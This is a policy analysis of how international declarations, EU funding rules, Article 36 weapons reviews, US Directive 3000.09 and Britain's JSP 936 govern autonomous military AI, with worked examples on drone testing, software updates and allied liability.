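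An expert commission set up by the Dutch government made five core recommendations, but only two appear in the Pathways, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a Singaporean research school. The Pathways leave out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit endorsed the Pathways there. RSIS counted 40 by 26 February, and a later list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. That list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. The other eight are the United States, Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro and North Macedonia. New Zealand, which is outside NATO, is also missing. China has not endorsed it either, so this is the first REAIM document without either superpower.

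Some delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and Europe had made governments wary of signing joint texts (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries move fast. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, emphasise the transatlantic tension, arguing that governments unsure of their standing with a great power hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. Washington had turned against international rules on military AI in general.

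The allies missing from the Pathways give some support to Horowitz and Kahn. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists the Baltic states and Slovakia among its early endorsers. It already called for rigorous testing, trained users and senior oversight, so these states had accepted fairly concrete promises when the United States was leading. Fear of Russia doesn't explain the pattern by itself, because Finland, Norway and Ukraine all border Russia and endorsed the Pathways. The Baltic states may depend more heavily on American protection, but none of the reports explains why they didn't endorse the Pathways.

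No government had agreed to host a fourth summit when RSIS wrote in February. Some of the discussion has moved to the United Nations. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a new forum there. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions too, so this is partly the same effort among more countries.

### The promises compared

| Text | Who is covered | Main verbs | Stages covered | What must be reported | What follows a breach |
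|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | NATO and its members | "commit" and "will", with one "shall" | Development and use | Self-assessments inside NATO's own bodies; nothing from members | No penalty |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsing states | "should" for the measures, "will" for the follow-up | Development, deployment and use | "Appropriate information" on implementation | No penalty |
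| Call to Action, 2023 | States, companies, researchers and others | "recognise", "invite", "encourage" | Development, deployment and use | Nothing | No penalty |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | The same groups | "affirm", "stress", "should"; "must" for existing law | Development, deployment and use | Nothing | No penalty |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | The same groups | "invite", followed by verbs from "conduct" to "consider" | Planning to decommissioning | Voluntary exchange of information between states | No penalty |

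NATO's principles use the word "shall" only once, in a statement about human responsibility. In a treaty that word would normally create a duty, but here it has only political force. The allies' texts all cover development, which the UN experts' report of September 2026 no longer mentions, but none of them prohibits a weapon.

### What governability would require of an engineer

Suppose an engineer is designing a drone that finds tanks with a camera and attacks them. The buyer wants it to satisfy NATO's principle of governability.

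The engineer first needs a precise statement of the drone's purpose, because behaviour is "unintended" only relative to an intention. "Attack enemy armour" is too vague. A usable specification would list the vehicle types, the boundaries of the search area, the maximum flight time and the minimum confidence level required for the software to treat an object as a tank.

The drone then needs a way to detect when it is outside those limits. A separate monitoring program could compare the satellite position with the drone's own motion sensors, and check whether the camera images resemble the ones used in training. Any monitor will raise false alarms. Suppose it checks once a second during a 20-minute flight and wrongly reports a fault once in every 1,000 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that a healthy drone passes all 1,200 checks is 0.999^1,200, or about 30%, so false alarms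 would end seven flights in ten. Cutting that to one in twenty would require an error rate of no more than about one in 23,000 checks.

Alternatively, the drone could break off only after three alarms in a row. That would remove most random errors, but at 30 metres a second the drone would fly 60 metres between the first alarm and the third. It would also help less than it would if errors were independent, because real errors come in clusters. Smoke that causes an error now will probably still cause one a second later.

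Next, the engineer must decide what the drone should do when it detects a fault. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets that monitor themselves and can self-destruct much faster than a person could order them to. But a rocket usually flies over sea or empty land, where wreckage does little harm. A munition above a town has no equally safe option. It could disarm its warhead and fly away, if it has enough fuel and its navigation still works.

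An operator's stop command works only if the drone receives it, so a drone built to fly through jamming must be able to stop itself. The command also needs protection, since an enemy who could imitate it might disable a whole swarm. Allies can have a similar worry about one another. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster about Britain's dependence on American technology.

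Finally, testers would jam the radio link, feed the drone false positions, park buses among the tanks and record how often it broke off its attack in time. NATO's principle sets no pass mark, so a ministry that demands success in 99% of trials and one that accepts 80% could both call the drone governable.

The Political Declaration is even looser. Its first version, reported in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, would have had states design systems that could be deactivated. In the final version, deactivation is only one example of an appropriate safeguard. Steene and Jenks explain that the safeguard should match the seriousness of the failure, which is sensible, but each state judges this for itself.

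Even a strict test of governability would miss some dangerous errors. If planners wrongly include a type of civilian bus in the target profile, a drone that attacks one is doing what they intended, so monitoring for unintended behavior would not flag the attack or trigger the off switch. The principle of lawfulness does cover this mistake.

### Do promises without penalties change anything?

Governments can later attach penalties to a non-binding principle by writing it into procurement contracts. If a ministry writes "breaks off in 99% of trials" into a contract, a supplier that misses the figure may lose its payment. The NATO strategy and the Pathways both encourage this use of procurement. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has launched voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI, which are also meant to help governments buy it responsibly. Staff from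 Microsoft and Hitachi America collaborated on them. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines the risk that companies that help to write such guidance will shape it to suit themselves.

Allies could also help one another with training. Horowitz and Kahn argue that armed forces currently want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that many are adopting it with haphazard policies or none. A country with few specialists could borrow a tested training course or review procedure from an ally. Horowitz and Kahn would like REAIM to take over some of the practical help that the Political Declaration used to provide. Other countries could improve their own forces even if the United States and China stay away.

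A shared vocabulary also has some use. When two allies use the term "governability", an officer from one can ask the other how a drone detects faults and who can switch it off. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, hopes that middle powers will keep a code of conduct alive until the military powers see its value. That is possible, but it doesn't show that the promises work now. The best evidence would be a weapon that a ministry redesigned, delayed or cancelled because it failed one of the principles. UNIDIR, like Horowitz and Kahn, describes consultations, guidelines and training, but no such weapon.

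Critics can reply that the allies mostly promised to do what they were already doing. NATO says its principles rest on commitments under which it "has historically operated". Steene and Jenks trace the declaration's measure on bias to the Pentagon's existing ethical principles, and they cite the reviews already required by Directive 3000.09 as an example of senior oversight. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in an international law journal, likewise presents the text as an extension of earlier American policy. On this view, the United States gained international support for its existing practices while giving up very little.

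This objection is strongest against the United States. A country with no policy on military AI would have to write one to keep the same promises. Even for the Pentagon, the declaration went beyond the directive by calling for senior oversight of high-consequence AI that is not a weapon, which would include software that selects targets. We can't tell from the text whether that promise changed what the Pentagon did.

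Money is another difficulty. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argues that the Blueprint will achieve little unless countries commit resources to it. Test ranges, lawyers and training courses compete with weapons for the same budget, and the texts also encourage spending on AI. One aim of the NATO strategy is to "accelerate and mainstream" AI adoption, and the Blueprint stresses that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and development.

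Britain has probably made as many of these promises as any ally. It belongs to NATO and AUKUS, co-hosted the Seoul summit, and endorsed both the Political Declaration and the Pathways. It also plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. Yet in October 2026 Cole and Wilkinson were still urging the government to make testing mandatory and to be open about how it puts military AI into use. Britain had already accepted weaker versions of both demands, agreeing that military AI should undergo rigorous testing and that it would release whatever information about its own conduct it considered appropriate.

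## Which binding rules reach these weapons before they are built?

Democracies have adopted two major pieces of binding law on AI, and both leave weapons out.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to document them, test them and design them so that people can oversee them. But Article 2(3) exempts AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, so it covers a private arms manufacturer as well as an army. Lawmakers included it because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and because they considered international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used in lethal force.

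The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States and Britain signed it, but Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence. The Council's 1949 statute already excluded defence from its work, so the negotiators had little room to include it.

These reasons are respectable, but they leave a practical gap. IHL restricts whom a commander may attack, but it does not require a manufacturer to keep logs or record where its training images came from. The AI Act imposes such duties on companies that sell software for sorting job applications, but not on companies that make target recognisers. Because the exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, the Act does apply to a recognition model that a supplier sells to both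 armies and police forces, and some of the extra care may carry over to the military version.

### A condition on European money

EU funding can carry stricter conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) set up the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint development of military technology by groups of companies and research bodies. The fund runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of about €7.3 billion, according to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025). Article 10(6) of the regulation denies support for developing "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in "strikes against humans".

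In *The European Defence Fund* (2024), an analysis for the campaign group Article 36, European Parliament lawyer Anna Turek describes the clause as the first binding act at the international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. All 27 member governments voted for it, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Those governments can hardly argue now that the phrase is too vague to put into law.

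The clause became narrower during drafting. The European Commission had proposed only a passage in the preamble. Parliament moved the issue into the binding text, and its first version excluded weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". Negotiators later removed "individual" and added "the possibility for" and "against humans".

Those edits change which weapons the Fund can support. Parliament's first version would probably have excluded a munition like the Harpy, because nobody controls which particular radar it attacks. The final version allows it, because a radar is not a human. A drone that can ask its operator for consent offers "the possibility" of control, even if the crew can switch that setting off. A drone that targets tanks is harder to classify, because tanks have crews and the regulation does not settle whether destroying one counts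 as a strike against humans. A drone that targets people and gives nobody a way to control its targeting decisions is the clearest case for exclusion.

The regulation also exempts "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". An automatic gun that shoots down missiles does not need this exemption, because the restriction covers only strikes against people. The exemption therefore either serves as reassurance or allows the Fund to pay for defensive systems that might strike people, such as a gun that guards the perimeter of a base. The regulation does not define "countermeasures".

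The rule applies only to EU money. The Fund normally covers up to 20% of the cost of a prototype, or as much as 55% with bonuses, and governments or companies pay the rest. A government that wanted an excluded weapon could still pay the full cost itself. The Fund's preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, links eligibility to developments in international law. If a treaty banned more of these weapons, those weapons would also become ineligible for EU funding.

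### Has the Fund refused a weapon?

Applicants first assess their own proposals. According to Turek, they must state which functions of a weapon will be autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. If the system supports human decisions, they must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important ones. Commission staff and independent experts then screen the answers and send serious cases to a fuller ethics assessment. The Commission must reject any proposal it finds ethically unacceptable.

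The European Commission screened 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls and sent six, about 4%, to a full assessment. Its summary of these checks does not give the outcome for the six. Each year, between 10% and 15% of proposals failed the general admissibility and eligibility tests, but a proposal can fail those for reasons unrelated to autonomy, such as foreign control of a company. No refusal under Article 10(6) appears to be on the public record.

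That silence is hard to interpret. Companies may know the rule and keep excluded weapons out of their applications, so that it works without enforcement, or the questionnaire may be easy to satisfy. ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups that oppose the arms trade, takes the second view and calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". In a request published as *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*, the network asked for the documents behind the checks on 101 funded projects. In June 2024 it appealed for the release of three documents that the Commission had identified as relevant but had not disclosed.

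### The newer funds

Two newer sources of EU defence money do not repeat the rule, and one of them is far larger than the Fund.

The European Defence Industry Programme helps companies increase production and governments buy weapons together. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2025) bars funding for a lethal autonomous system if it works "outside a responsible chain of human command and control" or if nobody could use it lawfully under IHL. This is in some ways broader than the Fund's rule, because it covers production and purchases, makes no exception for defence and is not limited to strikes against humans. But the test is much easier to meet. If an officer launches a munition under orders, it is arguably inside a chain of command even if it selects every target itself. A weapon that would be unlawful in a town can still be used lawfully in an empty desert. The same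 article bars funding for cluster munitions outright, so the lawmakers could have written an unconditional exclusion for autonomous weapons too.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025) set up SAFE, which lends governments money for joint purchases of arms, including missiles, drones and AI. It has no clause on autonomous weapons, and its preamble only leaves existing international bans in place. For larger drones and military AI, contractors must be able to change the design, including a drone's software, without restrictions from countries outside the scheme. The regulation does not require that a person be able to stop the drone.

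| EU instrument | Size | Autonomous weapons it will not pay for | Defensive exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Defence Fund, 2021 | About €7.3 billion | Lethal ones that strike humans without the possibility of meaningful human control | Yes |
| European Defence Industry Programme, 2025 | €1.5 billion, including €300 million for Ukraine | Lethal ones outside a responsible human chain of command, or unusable under IHL | No |
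| SAFE, 2025 | Up to €150 billion in loans | No rule of its own | Not needed |

SAFE can lend about twenty times the Fund's whole budget. A company could in principle develop an autonomous weapon with national money and then sell it to governments that pay with SAFE loans. The Fund also closes at the end of 2027, and its rule will lapse unless a successor repeats it.

### How a state reviews a new weapon

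The most widely applicable binding rule, Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The protocol has more than 170 parties. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so the review should begin while engineers can still change the design.

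Procedures vary, but a reviewer would typically go through these steps:

1. *Decide what needs a review.* The treaty covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A new drone qualifies, and so does an old drone with new targeting software. Lawyers are less sure about software that only proposes targets.
2. *Establish the intended use.* The reviewer records the targets, places and conditions for which commanders want the weapon. A state does not have to consider every possible misuse, since a soldier can misuse any rifle.
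3. *Check for specific bans.* A treaty that the state has joined may prohibit the whole type, as with blinding lasers.
4. *Apply the general rules.* The reviewer asks whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. Parties to the protocol must also consider severe damage to the environment.
5. *Reach a decision.* The reviewer may approve the weapon, reject it or set conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

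A legal review of a rifle relies mostly on evidence about ballistics and wounds, because the soldier decides what to shoot. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the soldier's job, so its reviewer also needs to know how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, whether rain makes this worse and what it does when it loses its radio link. Lawyers depend on engineers to find this out, and some of those engineers may work for the manufacturer.

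Article 36 does not require a state to publish its reviews, and no international body checks whether they happen. Published counts have generally found no more than about twenty states with a known review procedure, including Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Others may review weapons without announcing it, but many probably have no regular procedure. Most endorsers of the Pathways to Action, which invited states to conduct such reviews, already had a treaty duty to do so.

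### Reviews in the United States

The United States has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since 1974, three years before Additional Protocol I existed. Pentagon lawyers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether a specific rule prohibits it. US allies ask similar questions but can reach different answers. The United States has not joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, so its lawyers can approve weapons that most European reviewers would have to reject.

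A weapon is inherently indiscriminate only if nobody can aim it at a lawful target or limit its effects as the law requires. That standard would not prohibit a munition like the Harpy, because a commander can send it against radars in a desert. The legal review therefore leaves much of the judgment to whoever decides where to use the weapon.

Directive 3000.09 adds a second check for some autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense issued the version described here in January 2023, and a 2026 order calls for a rewrite. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design to use. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines, even though a mine can explode without anyone choosing its particular victim. It also excludes anything that is not a weapon, which leaves out software for drawing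 up target lists.

Every weapon the directive covers needs testing and a legal review. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

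At the first review, the officials mainly check the design and the plans. They must confirm that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The weapon must also complete its attack within the intended time and area, or else break off or get instructions from its operator. At the second review, the officials must confirm that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, that its operators have suitable training and controls they can understand, and that lawyers have finished their review. Somebody must also monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause it to fail.

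The first review comes fairly late. Formal development starts at a point called Milestone B in major programmes, and after engineers have completed a preliminary design in others. By then a company may have a working prototype, and rejecting it would waste money the Pentagon has already spent.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
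- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment;
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The early Switchblade 600, whose operator picked the target, falls into the first group. A ship's automatic anti-missile gun falls into the second. A munition like the Harpy would need approval, because it searches for targets and is not used for local defense. So would a drone like the Altius, unless officials documented, as the directive requires, that they intended to use it only in a semi-autonomous mode. The directive also requires commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in ways that go beyond its exemption.

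Any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review and its checklist in a case of urgent military need. The separate duties to test the weapon and review it for legality remain, so both should still happen, though fewer senior people would ask to see the results.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon. If the lawyers and all three officials agree, the Pentagon can field a drone that finds and attacks people without an operator's approval. The European Defence Fund could not pay to develop that drone if meaningful human control over it were impossible. However, the Fund never checks whether the weapons it supports work as promised once soldiers have them, which the Pentagon's process is supposed to do.

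### Britain's JSP 936

The British Ministry of Defence published its own instruction, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, in November 2024. JSPs set rules that apply across the armed forces. JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, so it can apply to target-selection software and office tools that Directive 3000.09 would not cover.

JSP 936 relies less on a single approval step than the American directive does. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks of a system, record how they manage them, and update this work as the system changes. The riskiest projects go to senior officials or ministers. Weapons also need an Article 36 review, which for Britain is a treaty duty. British policy rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase almost as flexible as the American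 standard.

JSP 936 is the better model for decision-support systems because its scope is wider. The American directive is more precise about which weapons need approval, who must give it and what they must verify. Neither is a statute. A British official who ignores JSP 936 breaks an internal instruction, which the ministry can rewrite without a vote in Parliament. Cole and Wilkinson's October 2026 call for mandatory testing makes more sense given these limits.

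### A drone that changes every fortnight

Suppose Britain buys a strike drone that uses a camera to find tanks. Every two weeks, the manufacturer retrains the recognition software on new footage and sends it to the whole fleet. The airframe and warhead stay the same, but the drone goes through 26 versions in a year.

A full legal review of each version would leave the reviewers permanently behind. With no further reviews, the fleet could end the year attacking things that the original drone would have ignored. The Department of Defense has a useful test for this. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that it falls outside their approval. The same test could help a British reviewer to sort the updates:

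| What the update does | Does it need a new review? |
|---|---|
| Adds more pictures of the same tanks in the same region | Probably not, if tests show that accuracy has not fallen |
| Adds military trucks to the target list | Yes, because civilians drive similar trucks |
| Prepares the drone for towns instead of open farmland | Yes, because it will meet many more civilians |
| Teaches it to recognise tanks under netting | Perhaps, because it may start to attack other covered objects |
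| Lowers the confidence it needs before attacking | Yes, if the change is large enough to increase wrongful attacks |

The reviewer should compare each update with the originally approved version. If the manufacturer compares each one only with the one before, 26 small changes could add up to a very different weapon without any of them looking substantial.

The reviewer also needs test images that the manufacturer has not used for training. These should show buses, ambulances, tractors and tanks whose crews are surrendering, in the weather and light that the drone will meet. Suppose the reviewer wants to show that the drone wrongly attacks fewer than one in 100 civilian vehicles. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n independent tests without a mistake would be 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. The drone must therefore pass 299 tests in a row before the reviewer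 can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. For a limit of one in 1,000, it would have to pass 2,995.

Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the test, so a drone that attacks none of 299 buses in summer sunshine might still attack one in the snow.

Frequent updates also give a manufacturer more chances to pass by luck. A version with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299 tests. If the manufacturer submitted 26 such versions in a year and each was tested on new images, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95^26, or about 74%. Reusing the same images would be cheaper, but the manufacturer might gradually tune its software to them. The reviewer therefore needs a steady supply of new images and a stricter pass mark than it would need for a single version.

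Computers can run thousands of recorded images through the recogniser in a short time, whereas testing it on that many cases with live flights would be far too slow and expensive. The Pentagon's directive encourages automated testing and simulation to check that updates have not weakened critical safety features. A reviewer could run the approved version and the update on the same footage, then have people examine every case where the two give different results.

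Slowing down the updates is not always safer. If troops discover that the drone attacks a certain type of ambulance, they need a correction within days, because the old version is dangerous for as long as it keeps flying. The directive requires the Pentagon's weapons to be quick to reprogram, partly so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour. The best arrangement is probably to approve a set of permitted changes in advance, along with the tests each update must pass and an earlier version to restore if an update fails. Any other change would go back to the lawyers.

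### Can one ally rely on another's review?

If the drone in this example were American, Britain could use the Pentagon's test results but could not simply adopt its legal conclusion. Article 36 requires each party to apply the rules that bind it, and Britain has accepted treaties that the United States has not. British commanders might also plan to use the drone in different places from the Americans. Under the ICRC's guide to weapons reviews, a buyer should reach its own conclusion rather than depend on the seller's.

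Sharing evidence would still save a lot of work. A small ally may not have a test range or thousands of labelled images of Russian vehicles, so American data could help it do a better review. To be useful, the data must include the failures and the conditions in which they happened. A certificate that the weapon passed is little help to a lawyer who has to decide whether it can operate near a town. But the seller may refuse to share these details because they are classified or because the manufacturer owns them.

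The ally must also check which version of the software the evidence covers. If Britain retrains an American recogniser on its own footage, much as the AUKUS partners retrained shared models in their 2023 trial, the American tests no longer cover the software that British troops are using. An American export may also never have had a senior review, because Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that the Pentagon develops or fields. Foreign sales go through a separate process for protecting technology and deciding what to disclose.

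Joint reviews could solve some of these problems. Allies could agree on a test set, run it together and then write separate legal opinions. If those opinions differed, that would affect which allies could use the weapon in a joint operation.

### When the review is secret

Governments have a good reason to keep parts of a review secret. An enemy that knew the conditions in which a drone fails to recognise tanks would know how to hide them. But secrecy also protects a government that did a poor review or none at all.

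Courts can give only limited help in enforcing these rules. American judges usually decline to second-guess military decisions, and an internal directive gives outsiders few enforceable rights. British courts do not directly enforce treaties that Parliament has not written into domestic law, which makes it hard to sue over a missing Article 36 review. They can do more when a domestic rule requires a legal assessment. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the British government had acted unlawfully in licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia, because it had not assessed whether past Saudi strikes broke IHL. The judges, who considered some of the evidence in secret, did not decide whether the exports should continue, but they made the government take the decisions again. A law that required weapons reviews could give judges a similar role.

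In the EU, companies can challenge the Commission's funding decisions in court more easily than critics can. After the Commission refused to fund a sonar project, its coordinator, Fincantieri NexTech, asked the EU General Court to annul the decision, and the court held a hearing in March 2025. A campaign group that objected to a funded project would usually have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually, which is very difficult. It could more easily challenge a refusal to release documents. Lawsuits are therefore most likely to come from applicants who think the Commission was too strict.

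Parliaments have more power because they control money. Germany's defence ministry needs approval from the Bundestag's budget committee for contracts worth more than €25 million. The committee could refuse to release funds for a drone until members with access to classified papers had seen the drone's legal review. Other members could ask for facts that would not help an enemy, such as when the review took place, which software version it covered and whether anyone has reviewed later updates.

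Such questions are more effective when the law requires an answer. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to make the Fund's ethics procedures "as transparent as possible" and to cover them in its interim evaluation. The evaluation's summary of those procedures gave the numbers of screenings and full assessments. If the lawmakers had also required the Commission to report the outcomes and the grounds for each refusal, the public would know whether Article 10(6) had ever stopped a weapon.

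## Whose rules apply when allies fight together?

Two allies may have to fight side by side even if their lawyers reach different conclusions about the same drone. Joining a coalition does not release a state from its own treaties, laws or policies. *Legal interoperability* is the ability of allies with different legal duties to operate together while each meets its own. Coalitions more or less managed this long before they had networks of autonomous weapons, but their methods relied on people having time to object.

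### Caveats, red cards and Kosovo

A *national caveat* is a restriction that a government places on the forces it lends to a coalition. In Afghanistan, for example, Germany kept most of its troops in the north. Each country can also issue its own *rules of engagement*, the orders on when troops may use force, so soldiers from two countries on the same operation may be allowed to open fire under different conditions.

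For air strikes, a government may post an officer to the coalition's headquarters with a *red card*, the authority to refuse a target on that government's behalf. A refusal keeps that country's aircraft out of the attack, but another ally may still carry it out.

NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 shows how much such objections can achieve. Several governments reviewed sensitive targets before pilots attacked them, and French objections spared some. France opposed bombing bridges in Belgrade, and President Jacques Chirac later took credit for those still standing. French objections also delayed an attack on Serbian state television that planners had scheduled for 12 April, but NATO bombed the building on 23 April and killed 16 people. The United States also ran separate missions with its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles and withheld the details from its allies, so France could hardly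 object to them.

Relatives of the television workers sued 17 NATO members at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2001 that it had no jurisdiction. No international court has decided which allies should answer for that strike.

### One drone, several standards

The allies in Kosovo disagreed mainly about what to bomb. Allies that use autonomous weapons may also disagree about how much a person must do before the weapon attacks.

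Britain says that the "context-appropriate human involvement" it requires must result in meaningful human control. Gerald Mako's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (Lieber Institute, 2026) nevertheless places Britain closer to the United States than to Germany, because the British and American governments both prefer a flexible standard and consider existing law adequate. Germany insists that humans make decisions over life and death. France would prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, but accepts that people can exercise some of that control while developing and programming a weapon.

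Australia has not published an operational standard. Its defence AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, adherence to certain values and proportionate controls. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, the policy does not specify what commanders should check when an ally's AI recommends a strike.

In September 2025, 39 parties to the CCW and three observer states declared the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The text they supported, Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is closer to the British wording. It never uses the phrase "meaningful human control", although The Cove describes the 42 states as advocates of it. The 42 include 16 of NATO's 32 members, among them France, Germany and Italy, but the United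 States, Britain and Australia are not on the list.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a later draft said this control would involve a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time and space, assurance that only a human can change the mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The final report still requires "control and human judgment", but Türkiye said it does not read this as constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. A binding common standard is not close either, since the CCW's November conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

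Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a few square kilometres of farmland for half an hour and attack any tank it finds. The drone breaks off if it leaves the area or runs out of time. Enemy jamming then cuts the radio link, so nobody can see what the drone is about to hit or call it back.

| Standard | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|
| United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Probably, if senior officials approved the drone, because the commander chose the place, time and type of target |
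| NATO: "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Probably, for similar reasons |
| Britain: "context-appropriate human involvement" | Perhaps, in empty farmland; much less likely near a village |
| Joint statement: "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Unclear; the later draft's test would depend on whether a drone that can only deactivate itself is good enough |
| Meaningful human control over each use of force | No, because nobody can understand or limit the individual strike |
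| Australia | No published operational standard to apply |

The same strike therefore passes the American test but fails the one campaigners want. If the drone hits an enemy tank in an empty field, the strike may also comply fully with IHL. In that case, a German officer who refused to take part would be following German policy, but the ally that went ahead would not have broken international law. That matters for liability, because a state can be liable for assisting an unlawful act but not for assisting one that only conflicts with its own policy.

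### What an ally must know to be liable

The usual starting point is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice accepted in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law.

Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances that make the act unlawful and if the act would also be unlawful for the helper. The second condition protects an ally that has not accepted the rule. A treaty may also address joint operations between a helper that has accepted a ban and a partner that has not, as the cluster munitions treaty does.

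The help does not have to be essential, but the Commission's commentary says it should contribute significantly to the act.

Knowledge is harder to establish. Suppose one ally supplies satellite images that its partner uses to bomb a market. Article 16 makes the supplier liable if the partner had said it intended to bomb the market and the supplier sent the images for that purpose, but not if the supplier reasonably believed the target was a barracks. Now suppose the partner has already bombed three markets using similar images, says each was a mistake, and asks for more. The supplier has good reason to worry but doesn't know what will happen next.

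The Commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the unlawful act. Some lawyers read this as a separate requirement of intent, while others think it is enough that the helper is practically certain of the result. Many would also hold a state responsible if it deliberately avoided learning of the act. The Geneva Conventions may be stricter, since they require states to "ensure respect" for their rules. The ICRC understands this to forbid help when a state expects its partner to commit violations, but the United States does not accept that the duty extends that far.

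### Five seconds for three countries

NATO is building a network in which these questions will arise quickly. Brigadier Chris Gent of Allied Land Command wants sensors along the eastern flank to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries", according to C4ISRNET's *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026). Effectors are weapons and other devices that act on a target. NATO planned to hold a first cross-border test between at least two members by the end of 2026, Rozouvan reported in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*.

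Suppose state A's sensor detects what looks like a rocket launcher preparing to fire at allied troops. State B's targeting model identifies it as a launcher, and state C's munition is circling nearby. The launcher will be ready to fire in 20 seconds. The munition needs 12 seconds to reach it, so the allies have eight seconds to decide whether to strike. Sending the data and running the model takes three of those seconds, which leaves five for a human decision.

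Each country can still object, but at different times:

- *Before the mission*, A can withhold its data from strikes near towns. B can remove some types of target from the model or forbid certain uses of it. C can program the munition with limits on area, time and targets.
- *During the five seconds*, an officer can look at an image and press a button, but has no time to consult a lawyer or trace how the model reached its answer.
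- *During the 12-second dive*, C's operator can call off the munition if the radio link works. A and B can do so only if C has given them access to the controls. This is technically possible, since the AUKUS navies have already controlled one another's autonomous systems, according to Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026).

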